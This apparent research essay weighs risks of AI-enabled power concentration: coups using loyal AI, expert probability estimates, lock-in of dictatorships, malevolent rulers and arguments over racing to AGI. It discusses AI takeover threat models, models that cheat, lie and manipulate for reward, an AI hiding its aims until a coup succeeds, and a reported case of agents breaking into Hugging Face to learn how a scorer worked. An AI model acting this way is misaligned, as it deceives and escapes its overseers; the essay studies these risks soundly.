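Legislatures could watch both the companies and the head of government. Forethought wants representatives of all the main parties to be told what the most capable systems can do and who is using them. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has called for the government to get reports on how much of AI development the companies have automated. Such reports could show when a company has few people left who could object to a power grab.

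It matters who reads the reports. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* says a White House task force on AI recently adopted its charter and is working on procedures for reporting hacks and rogue models. The task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, could improve the president's oversight of companies, but it gives Congress no oversight of the president. Besides access to reports, a legislature needs technical staff and the willingness to confront a leader from the majority party.

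Amodei told CBS in September that he feared abuse by a single government as much as abuse by a single company. He proposed some form of joint governance by democracies, which he expected to take years. An ally with access to the same systems could warn Americans about an attempted coup, although the US government might not want to give foreigners that much information.

A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before trying to take over. Forethought replies that a president acting alone cannot change a supplier's terms, and that removing a safeguard would alert everyone who benefits from it. It also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who might take a chance to seize power but would not spend years creating one. This is a good reason to introduce the safeguards before anyone has AI capable of a coup, when leaders don't yet know who would gain from not having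 them.

### Whether the AI would keep the power

A leader planning a coup with AI would face the same control problem as a state trying to use AI to disarm its rivals, because the AI might keep the power for itself. A chief executive or president who understood this danger might decide not to try.

A plotter has plenty of reason to worry about whether AI systems would stay loyal. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and none of the available fixes works reliably. He thinks an uncontrolled group of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, without any human leader.

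Forethought accepts that an AI might betray the person it helped, but thinks people would be less likely to attempt a coup with AI that was obviously disobedient. However, an AI with hidden aims could behave well until the coup had succeeded and then take control. The plotter and everyone else would lose, and the country's elected government would already be gone.

Secret loyalties make it harder for the plotter to trust the model. If a model's loyalty to a chief executive is hidden too well for anyone to detect, the executive may also be unable to tell whether it is really loyal to an engineer, a foreign government or itself. A careful leader would want better tools for detecting hidden aims before relying on such a model, but auditors could use the same tools to expose the plot. A reckless leader might go ahead without those tools, especially if they expected to lose office, go to prison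 or see a rival take power first.

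## How likely each scenario is judged to be

Nobody has yet won a race to AGI, so every probability given for these scenarios is a judgement. The most relevant estimate comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous November post for the newsletter of Forethought, the research group behind *AI-Enabled Coups*. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem.

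The 23% is a total for several routes, and more than half of it comes from routes that involve presidents, prime ministers or autocrats. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy forms an alliance with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. This figure is low mainly because a government could notice a company's growing power and curb it. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's order in June 2026, which supports this reasoning, at least while governments are still stronger than the companies.

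These figures combine gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. Such a model can keep guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence. If heads of government account for more than half of the 23%, their share is more than 11.5 percentage points. The estimate for the company routes would have to rise by about 40% to reach that level, and a gut estimate can easily be wrong by that much. The figures therefore give some reason to worry more about presidents and party leaders than about chief executives, but not a strong one.

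The threshold of 25 people also leaves out part of the state scenario. If a democracy used superintelligence to dominate every other country while its own voters could still replace their leaders, billions of people would lose control of their future, but not to a group of fewer than 25. A terrorist group that killed a billion people without taking power would not count either.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ordered the actors in a similar way, without giving probabilities, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He listed those he feared might use powerful AI to seize control: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. His order reflects both how likely he thinks each outcome is and how bad it would be. He has an interest in putting companies last,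 although he could have left them out. Terrorists are not on the list because he discusses individuals and small groups separately, as a danger of mass destruction.

### Five-year estimates from 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The study had 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks over the following five years. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce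 the risks.

Three of the 24 risks are relevant to a bad winner. "Weapons and cyberattacks" is the use of AI to develop weapons or malware, or to cause mass harm. "Power centralisation" is the concentration of power and resources among those who own or control powerful AI. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that companies or states race to deploy AI and release unsafe systems as a result. This is closer to a careless winner than to a malicious one. The table gives the average probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030.

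| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The three intervals in the middle column overlap so much that the experts' answers do not establish which risk is most likely to end in catastrophe. The difference is clearer in the right-hand column, where safeguards cut the figure for competitive dynamics by more than half but that for power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the ones best placed to benefit from it. The comparison is still rough, because Saeri and colleagues described the safeguards only briefly and each expert may have imagined different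 ones.

In the experts' estimates, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable intangible harm, such as global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in". The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Even at $100 billion, a wave of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not the chance that terrorists kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

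The categories are also broader than the scenarios. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing a commercial chatbot, so the figure cannot be divided between states and terrorists. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high probability of catastrophic harm because they expect a few companies to become extremely rich, without expecting anyone to take over a country.

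The averages also hide large disagreements. If half of the experts thought a catastrophe from power centralisation had a 2% chance and the other half thought 34%, the average would be the same 18%. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks such as power centralisation, which have no historical record. The 95% intervals show how far the average might have moved with a different selection of experts. They don't measure how much the experts disagreed or how far they were from the truth.

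The figures may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Each rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people answered for any one risk. Specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%. Saeri and colleagues point out that those tournaments set a much higher bar for a catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths, which accounts for at least some of the gap.

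However, the experts might give higher figures for cyberattacks today. They gave their last answers in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic built models that it considered too good at hacking to release widely.

All the experts, whatever their field, also chose the three risks that worried them most over the same five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), which matches the order in the table.

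### Older surveys and ratings

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of AI safety and governance researchers. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and to say which of five kinds of scenario was responsible. Three involved AI systems escaping human control. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and war made worse by AI.

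According to Martin, who used the survey as a starting point, the median answers gave about 40% to war, misuse and "other" combined. "Other" accounted for 20%, leaving about 20% for war and misuse. The researchers had been told to assume that a catastrophe occurred, so somebody who thought the chance of such a catastrophe was 10% would put the chance of one through war or misuse at only about 2%. The researchers were also very unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of two out of seven.

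The five scenarios did not include a permanent dictatorship, but some respondents described one under "other", which led Martin to add a category for totalitarianism. That was five years before nonplus tried to answer the same question in 2026. A low figure for power concentration in an old survey may only mean that respondents weren't asked about it.

Martin then rated the plausibility of each category, calling the scores "initial intuition and judgement". War received a moderate rating. Totalitarianism received a low one because totalitarian states have been rare and a modest increase in authoritarianism seemed more likely than complete control. "Decay", in which AI makes society more fragile until something breaks, received the highest. This category includes the stories of terrorists with AI-designed weapons and of AdvanTech, the company that protects its monopoly by manipulating the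 media. Its rating therefore covers two of the three scenarios about bad winners, as well as several in which nobody has bad intentions.

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked a much broader group of 2,778 people who publish in the field how much concern various scenarios deserved. 73% said that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the same share said so of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These figures measure concern rather than probability, since a person can be extremely concerned about something unlikely if it would be bad enough. They show that worry about misuse extends well beyond specialists in AI risk.

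### Why the estimates do not form one ranking

These numbers measure different things, so ranking them in a single list would not show which scenario is most likely. The next table shows how they differ.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI systems take over | Open | Developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Open, with superintelligence this century | Alignment is solved | About 23% |
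| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks | 2025–2030 | No new safeguards | 21% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | War or misuse is to blame | Open | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | About 20% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from power centralisation | 2025–2030 | No new safeguards | 18% |

The two figures for concentrated power are hard to compare, because nonplus's 23% has no fixed end date and the experts' 18% covers five years. If the 23% applied to the rest of the century and were spread evenly over the 74 remaining years, it would be less than 2% for each five-year period, about a tenth of the experts' figure. An even spread is unrealistic, because the danger would be greatest around the time superintelligence arrived. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. One of the experts might count an economy dominated by a few rich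 companies as a catastrophe, while nonplus counts only control of the future by a tiny group.

The assumptions are a bigger problem than the dates. Christiano estimates a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. He hopes they will be more careful, but thinks realistic policies would still leave a very high risk. nonplus excludes this risk by assuming that alignment is solved. Suppose superintelligence arrives, it takes over in half of all cases, and alignment is solved in the other half. The 23% would then apply only to the second half, so the overall chance of a tiny group ending up in control would be 11.5%. This is a simplification, because AI might not take over even if alignment is unsolved, and Christiano's estimate applies to a policy that governments may not follow.

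Comparing estimates within one source is safer than comparing them across sources, because the same people answered under the same assumptions. nonplus considers a head of government more likely to win than a company leader acting alone. The Delphi panel's estimates for weapons and concentrated power did not clearly differ. The only figures for a terrorist group building AGI first are guesses, such as the one in eight on the forum and the commenter's one in 20 million, and these are too far apart to settle much.

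### Multiplying the premises of a scenario

The forum reached its estimate of one in eight by splitting a scenario into premises and multiplying their probabilities. Splitting a scenario into steps is useful even without numbers, because it shows where somebody could intervene. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass death. Somebody could intervene by securing the model or by stopping the release.

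Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier premises as given. For premises A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

People often judge the probability of each premise separately, rather than given that the others are true. That works if the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the others. The forum post gave each of its three premises a probability of a half. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is one in eight. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from zero, when they can never all be true at once, to one in two, when they are always true or false together. A group skilled enough to steal the code is probably also better at using it, which would push the result above one in eight.

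A more realistic example, in which one state gains control over all the others, has three premises: the state's lead in AI becomes very large, its rivals fail to stop it in time, and its AI keeps following orders. An intelligence explosion would make the first two more likely and the third less likely. The numbers below are invented and based on a 50% chance of an explosion.

| Premise | If there is an explosion | If progress is gradual | Average |
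|---|---|---|---|
| The lead becomes very large | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Rivals fail to stop the leader | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The AI keeps following orders | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The first two premises tend to be true together. The chance of both is 64% in an explosion and 4% otherwise, which averages to 34%. Someone who judged each premise separately would give every one 50%, and treating the first two as independent would then put the chance of both too low, at 50% × 50% = 25%.

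The premise about obedience has the opposite effect, because it tends to be false when the other two are true. The chance that all three hold is 12.8% in an explosion (80% × 80% × 20%) and 3.2% with gradual progress (20% × 20% × 80%). The average is 8%, whereas assuming independence gives 12.5%. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the answer, and correcting for only part of it may give a worse estimate than ignoring it. For example, correcting the combined chance of the first two premises to 34% but leaving the third at 50% gives 17%, more than twice the right answer.

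Multiplying conditional probabilities leads to the same 8%. Learning that the lead has become very large makes an explosion more likely, which raises the chance that rivals fail from 50% to 68%. Learning that they have failed too makes an explosion almost certain, and the chance that the AI still obeys drops to about 24%. Multiplying the 50% chance of a very large lead by 68% and 24% gives 8%. Few people could estimate the 68% and 24% by intuition. It is easier to decide how likely an explosion is, estimate the premises separately with and without one, and then average the results, as the table does.

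This example also bears on nonplus's estimate. Assuming that alignment is solved removes the premise that works against the others, which would raise the figure in the table from 8% to 34%. An estimate of how likely people are to seize power with perfectly obedient AI can therefore be much higher than an estimate for the AI they might really have.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's premises can mislead even when the premises are independent. Small errors accumulate, so raising each of three premises from 50% to 70% raises the result from 12.5% to 34%. A sceptic can also make any scenario look negligible by dividing it into ten steps and giving each a modest probability, while a worried person can make it look more likely by merging those steps into two. Someone who adds a step should therefore ask whether it is a new obstacle or part of one already on the list. For example, if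 a terrorist group has stolen a model's weights, it almost certainly has skilled hackers, so that step should get a probability close to 100%.

Some scenarios do not have steps in a fixed order. Chin treats a chemical or biological attack as a linear pathway, in which each step leads to the next. Other pathways contain feedback loops, where small failures affect one another and grow. A race between states looks more like the pathways with feedback loops. If one state's lead frightens a rival, the rival may sabotage the leading state's programme, which shrinks the lead, or speed up its own, which makes both states less careful. The probability of the first premise then depends on how others react to it, which a single multiplication cannot represent.

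Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises also covers only one route to an outcome, and there may be several. If ten independent routes each had a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%. Showing that one route is unlikely therefore does not show that the outcome is unlikely. Here, correlation lowers the total. The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one, because the catastrophes probably share causes.

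## How bad each outcome would be, and how the scenarios compare

An unlikely scenario can matter more than a likely one if its outcome is much worse. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes the seriousness of a risk using three variables: scope, severity and probability. Scope runs from one person to nearly all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable to endurable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential risk is one that would be crushing for nearly all future generations.

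Bostrom's concept of scope covers both the people harmed immediately and later generations. Separating the two gives three measures of how bad an outcome is: how many people it harms, how badly it harms them, and whether the survivors or their descendants can recover.

### Extinction, mass killing, tyranny and benign rule

Extinction would kill everyone alive and leave nobody to recover. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

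Bostrom estimates that extinction could prevent at least 10^16 future lives of normal length, if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. The 8 billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that. The calculation assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and that creating a good life is worth as much as saving one. Someone who cares only about people who already exist would still think extinction terrible, but would count 8 billion lost lives rather than 10^16.

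A pathogen that killed a billion people would be a worse disaster than any in history, but it would leave 7 billion survivors, about as many people as there were in 2011. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. Bostrom thinks people would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain what would prevent recovery.

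Under a permanent tyranny most people might survive, but neither they nor their descendants could regain their freedom. Bostrom considers a permanently ruined future comparable in seriousness to extinction. Tyranny might be less bad than that, because people under dictatorships still have friends and raise children, and most of them would rather live than die. But if a ruler used advanced technology to keep people alive in order to torture them, extinction would be better.

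The harm from benign rule by a few is the least obvious. Everyone might have good food and medicine and still have no say in how the world is run. But nobody could correct the rulers if they made mistakes or remove them if they became cruel. A kindly ruler of the whole world in 1700 might well have kept slavery, because few powerful people then opposed it. Even if nobody complains, such rule loses 90% of the possible value if a free humanity would eventually have created a future ten times as good as the one the rulers allow.

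### Whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Lock-in is a state of affairs that its rulers can keep in place indefinitely. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat*, but they did not achieve lock-in. Hitler ruled for less than 13 years, the Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao's death, as Caplan points out in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. He asks whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or these were just unlucky.

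Caplan thinks a totalitarian state's survival depends mostly on succession. The state needs new leaders who share the founder's beliefs. If it lets them learn about freer countries, they may lose faith in the system, but if it isolates them, the state falls behind its rivals. He therefore sees two great dangers: technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn from.

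According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian states have usually fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession. To make a dictatorship permanent, AI would have to protect the ruler against all three.

AI could solve the problem of succession by helping scientists keep the ruler alive, or by governing after the ruler's death. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years or more. Human beliefs change between generations, but computers can store many exact copies of a goal and use them to correct errors. They could also use the copies to restore an AI system that had drifted from its original aims.

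Copying a goal exactly doesn't determine what it requires in circumstances its author never imagined. A dictator might order AI systems to protect the nation for ever without saying whether people who later settle on another planet still belong to it, and different systems might interpret the order differently. A ruler who lives for centuries could also change their mind, and a ruling group could split. Mikhail Gorbachev inherited the Soviet system and loosened it as its leader, without a revolution. So AI could remove the need for a successor, but the regime would stay the same only if the ruler kept wanting it to.

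The argument that AI could help a ruler prevent revolts is stronger. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million people, and the regime still fell in 1989. The regime knew about the protests, but its leaders and security forces were unwilling to crush them, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. AI could watch everyone more closely than those informers did, and robots built to obey the ruler would use force when ordered. The remaining threat would come from people close to the ruler, who might be able to change the robots' orders.

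An outside rival could still defeat or undermine a regime that didn't rule the whole world. AI might weaken this threat too, because a dictatorship that used AI to do its research would not need to expose its scientists to foreign ideas. Nuclear weapons could deter an invasion. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s and passed power from father to son twice, without AGI and with much freer neighbours. A regime could therefore lock in its rule over one country without controlling the world, although people elsewhere would remain free and might one day help its subjects. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers a future in which fanatics never win outright but permanently control part of the universe.

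Even a very stable regime would eventually fall unless its risk of falling kept shrinking. At a constant risk of 1% a year, a regime would have about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance, it would have to cut its yearly risk to about one in 1,400. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every century, the chance that the regime never falls is about 13%. To last indefinitely, a new dictatorship would therefore need to survive its first few centuries and keep reducing its risk of falling, and its AI would have to stay obedient throughout.

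Writing for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century. His estimate predates modern AI. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, though it calls its calculation highly simplified and very uncertain. Caplan also warned that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring about lasting totalitarianism. This is an objection to Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance against small destructive groups.

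### How much the ruler's character matters

A group that wants to end the world has a reason to kill everyone. A self-interested ruler usually doesn't, because the ruler benefits from having people to rule and wants to live in the same world. The harm from such a ruler is therefore likely to be less severe, but it may last much longer, because a ruler who wants power for its own sake has no natural point at which to give it up.

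According to Caplan's chapter, totalitarian governments were far more brutal than they needed to be to stay in power, mainly because they wanted to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with loyal AI systems could stay in power with even less terror, so a merely greedy winner might be fairly mild. A winner who wanted to remake humanity would still have a motive for cruelty after everyone had stopped resisting.

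Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about leaders whose personality makes cruelty more likely. They focus on four traits that tend to occur together:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance
- psychopathy: callousness and lack of guilt
- sadism: taking pleasure in other people's pain

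Hitler, Mao and Stalin seem to have had several of these traits. Hitler ordered the filming of the slow executions of people who had plotted to kill him, and reportedly watched the footage repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann fear that such a dictator, with an obedient AGI and technology that prevented death, would rule forever, with nobody left to restrain his sadism. People with these traits also take more risks and make more threats, so they might be more likely to start a war or lose control of their AI while seeking power.

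The historical evidence is suggestive but weak. Nobody can test the personality of a dead dictator, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. War, economic collapse and extreme ideologies also contributed to the worst atrocities. Althaus and Baumann accept these points and are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders make the long-term future worse. In favour of their view, some leaders with nearly unlimited power governed much better than others. Their examples include Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius.

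Cruel people might also be more likely to win, because they want power more. Suppose 2% of potential plotters are sadists, and sadists are ten times as likely as the others to attempt a takeover. Sadists would then make up about 17% of those who attempt one. Screening candidates for powerful jobs would help only if it worked on clever people who hide their cruelty. Althaus and Baumann note that diagnosed psychopaths are often people who ended up in prison, so researchers know least about the careful ones.

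A dangerous ruler may also sincerely believe that he is doing good. *What is malevolence?* warns that malevolent traits exist on a continuum and are compatible with moral convictions. Fanatics can be cruel because of their convictions. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that they refuse to compromise over what they hold sacred, overestimate their chances and may even welcome war. It reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish evil people. Agreeing with that statement doesn't mean someone would build a hell, but a winner with superintelligence might be able to.

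One reader objected, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, that people with a confident and apparently rational worldview have also enabled mass killing. The reader cited Indonesia in 1965–66, where between 500,000 and 1 million people were killed with Western encouragement and intelligence support. A comment on the LessWrong copy, written on behalf of the paper's authors, argues that the values of whoever holds power matter most, and that strong states with liberal norms have kept the peace. The Indonesian case shows that those norms may not protect foreigners. A winner who is neither a sadist nor a fanatic would therefore still be dangerous, though less so.

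### Human takeover against AI takeover

If a bad human actor doesn't win, the AI might take over instead, and many people who work on AI safety think that would be worse. Davidson (2025), a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively disagrees in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, but calls the piece a rough research note.

Davidson's argument starts from how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and everyday life still does when selfish acts go unseen. Developers mostly try to reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than a society can its citizens. He also thinks people are more likely than AI to act out of revenge or sadism. A human ruler might mishandle threats or dangerous technologies that a superintelligence would handle well, but could avoid this by following AI advice.

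Davidson accepts that comparing an average person with an average AI is misleading, because only some of either would seize power. Even if AIs had better values on average, those that seized power could be worse than the people who did. Suppose moral scores follow a bell curve in both groups. People average 0, and most score between −1 and 1. AIs average 1, but their values are so uncertain that most score between −2 and 4. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the average human who does so scores about −2.4 and the average AI about −3.6.

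He doubts that the threshold works like this in practice. An AI might have good aims but be unwilling to accept correction, so its takeover would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. He also expects AI to care about things that people recognise as valuable. His biggest reservation is that if developers rely more on automated tasks that reward success, such as writing software, the training that makes models kind will have less influence.

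Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* debated this last point. One argued that training by reward routinely gives AI systems unintended goals that could easily lead to extinction, whereas almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Another replied that no one has ever had enough power to test that claim about people, since past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that a dictator who could replace people with machines might kill most of them out of indifference.

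The disagreement is partly about what rulers want from other people. The first reader thought even tyrants want to be loved or feared by real human beings, so they would keep some alive. The other expected AI companions to satisfy them. Neither had much evidence. The first reader's better argument was that life under a tyrant, unlike extinction, leaves some chance of a return to freedom. But if a dictatorship could lock in its power for ever, human takeover would lose much of its advantage.

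Events in 2026 support both sides. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. Critics of reward-based training expect this sort of behaviour. But people can easily understand the agents' aim, and the agents showed no sign of cruelty. Paul Christiano's argument that current training increasingly teaches models to cheat weakens Davidson's claim that AI values will be good, but does little to weaken his claim that some human winners would be sadists.

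In practice, the choice may be narrower than the title of Davidson's note suggests. Another reader pointed out that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a future in which developers barely succeed at it with one in which they barely fail. If they barely failed, the AI might keep some human values, while if they barely succeeded, it would obey whoever controlled it.

### The scenarios side by side

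The table compares five routes to a bad outcome. As before, the likelihoods do not form a ranking.

| Route | Main obstacle | Likelihood as judged | Worst outcome | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group reaches AGI first | Lack of money and computing power | Guesses from one in eight to one in 20 million | Extinction | None after extinction |
| A small group causes a catastrophe without winning | Materials, practical skill and defenders | 21% by 2030 for all AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, without new safeguards | Billions of deaths, possibly extinction | Good if enough people survive |
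| A state dominates all others | Nuclear retaliation and sabotage | More than 11.5% for all routes through a head of government, if alignment is solved | Nuclear war or permanent world rule | Poor once no rival is left |
| A company becomes stronger than its government | The government can act while it is still stronger | About 8% for all routes through a company leader, if alignment is solved | Permanent rule by a few owners | Good early on, poor later |
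| A leader seizes power with loyal AI | AI must replace soldiers and officials, and obey | Part of the two figures above | Permanent rule by a sadist or fanatic | Better if other countries stay free |

One way to compare the outcomes is by expected loss, which is the chance of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of terrorists causing human extinction is 0.1% and the chance of a few people coming to rule everyone is 10%. Rule by a few would then be 100 times as likely, so its expected loss would equal that of extinction if it were 1% as bad.

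For people alive today, that means losing one's freedom for life would have to be about as bad as a 1% risk of death. Many people have taken much bigger risks to escape or resist a dictatorship, so this threshold is low. The chance of a cruel ruler could also be enough to meet it. If one ruler in 100 made everyone's life as bad as an ordinary life is good, the loss under that ruler would be twice as great as in extinction, since people would lose a good life and suffer a terrible one. That alone would make rule by a few people 2% as bad as extinction on average.

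The ranking also depends on whether future generations count. The next table adds a 5% chance that a small group kills a billion people and humanity then recovers. Each figure is the expected loss as a percentage of the loss from certain extinction.

| Moral view | Extinction (0.1% chance) | A billion deaths (5% chance) | Permanent rule by a few (10% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generations count, lost freedom costs 0.5% of a life's value | 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0.05 |
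| All generations count, lost freedom costs 20% | 0.1 | Almost 0 | 2 |
| Only people alive today count, lost freedom costs 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Only people alive today count, lost freedom costs 20% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 |

Somebody who values freedom highly should worry most about rule by a few, whether or not they count future generations. Somebody who values it little should worry most about extinction if they count future generations, and about mass killing if they don't. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives make a billion deaths look almost negligible in the first two rows, which many people would see as a reason to doubt the method.

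The high figure for rule by a few in the second row depends on lock-in. If only one such regime in 100 became permanent and the rest fell within a few centuries, the figure would drop from 2 to about 0.02, below the figure for extinction. The figure in the bottom row would hardly change, because people alive today would lose their freedom for life even if their descendants regained it.

Bostrom proposes maximising the chance of an outcome that isn't an existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb that avoids having to decide how much freedom is worth. Under this rule, a permanent tyranny that ruined humanity's prospects would count the same as extinction, so only their probabilities would matter. If the tyranny had a 10% chance and extinction 0.1%, the tyranny would deserve far more attention. The rule helps less with benign government by a few people, because people would first have to agree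 on whether a comfortable world without political freedom is a catastrophe.

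## Whether the fear of a malicious winner justifies racing

Anyone who thinks a cruel winner would be nearly as bad as extinction has a reason to want someone better to win. Advocates of racing assume that someone will build AGI, that whoever does so first will gain decisive power over everyone else, and that some of the candidates would abuse that power. They conclude that a better actor should get there first, even if it has to accept more risk.

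Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races if its decisions about advanced AI aim mainly at reaching AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they name several influential people who favour it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative" to win the race.

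Defenders of racing have a reasonable case. If a careful developer stops, a careless or cruel one may carry on. A developer with a long lead has time to pause and test its systems, which a trailing developer lacks. Alignment research may also need very capable models, both to study and to use as researchers, so slowing AI development could slow safety work too. And if AGI would cure diseases, more people would die of them with each year of delay.

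### Whether a rival would race anyway

The fear of a bad winner is a much stronger reason to race against a state or company that could come first than against a terrorist group. No terrorist group is among the leaders, so no laboratory needs to hurry to stay ahead of one. Hurrying may even help such a group, because it brings forward the day when somebody steals a very capable model or releases an open-weight one that is nearly as good.

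In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models had open weights. Some of this is out of date. By the end of 2026, the US government was restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips, and the leading American companies were releasing flagship models within days of one another. But Rendall and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

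If they are right, an American race might create the competitor that Americans fear. Chinese leaders who saw the United States pursuing a decisive advantage might conclude that they had to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. Defenders of racing can reply that they don't need certainty. If a rival will probably race, and losing to it would be terrible, holding back could still be a bad bet.

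### What the better actor would risk

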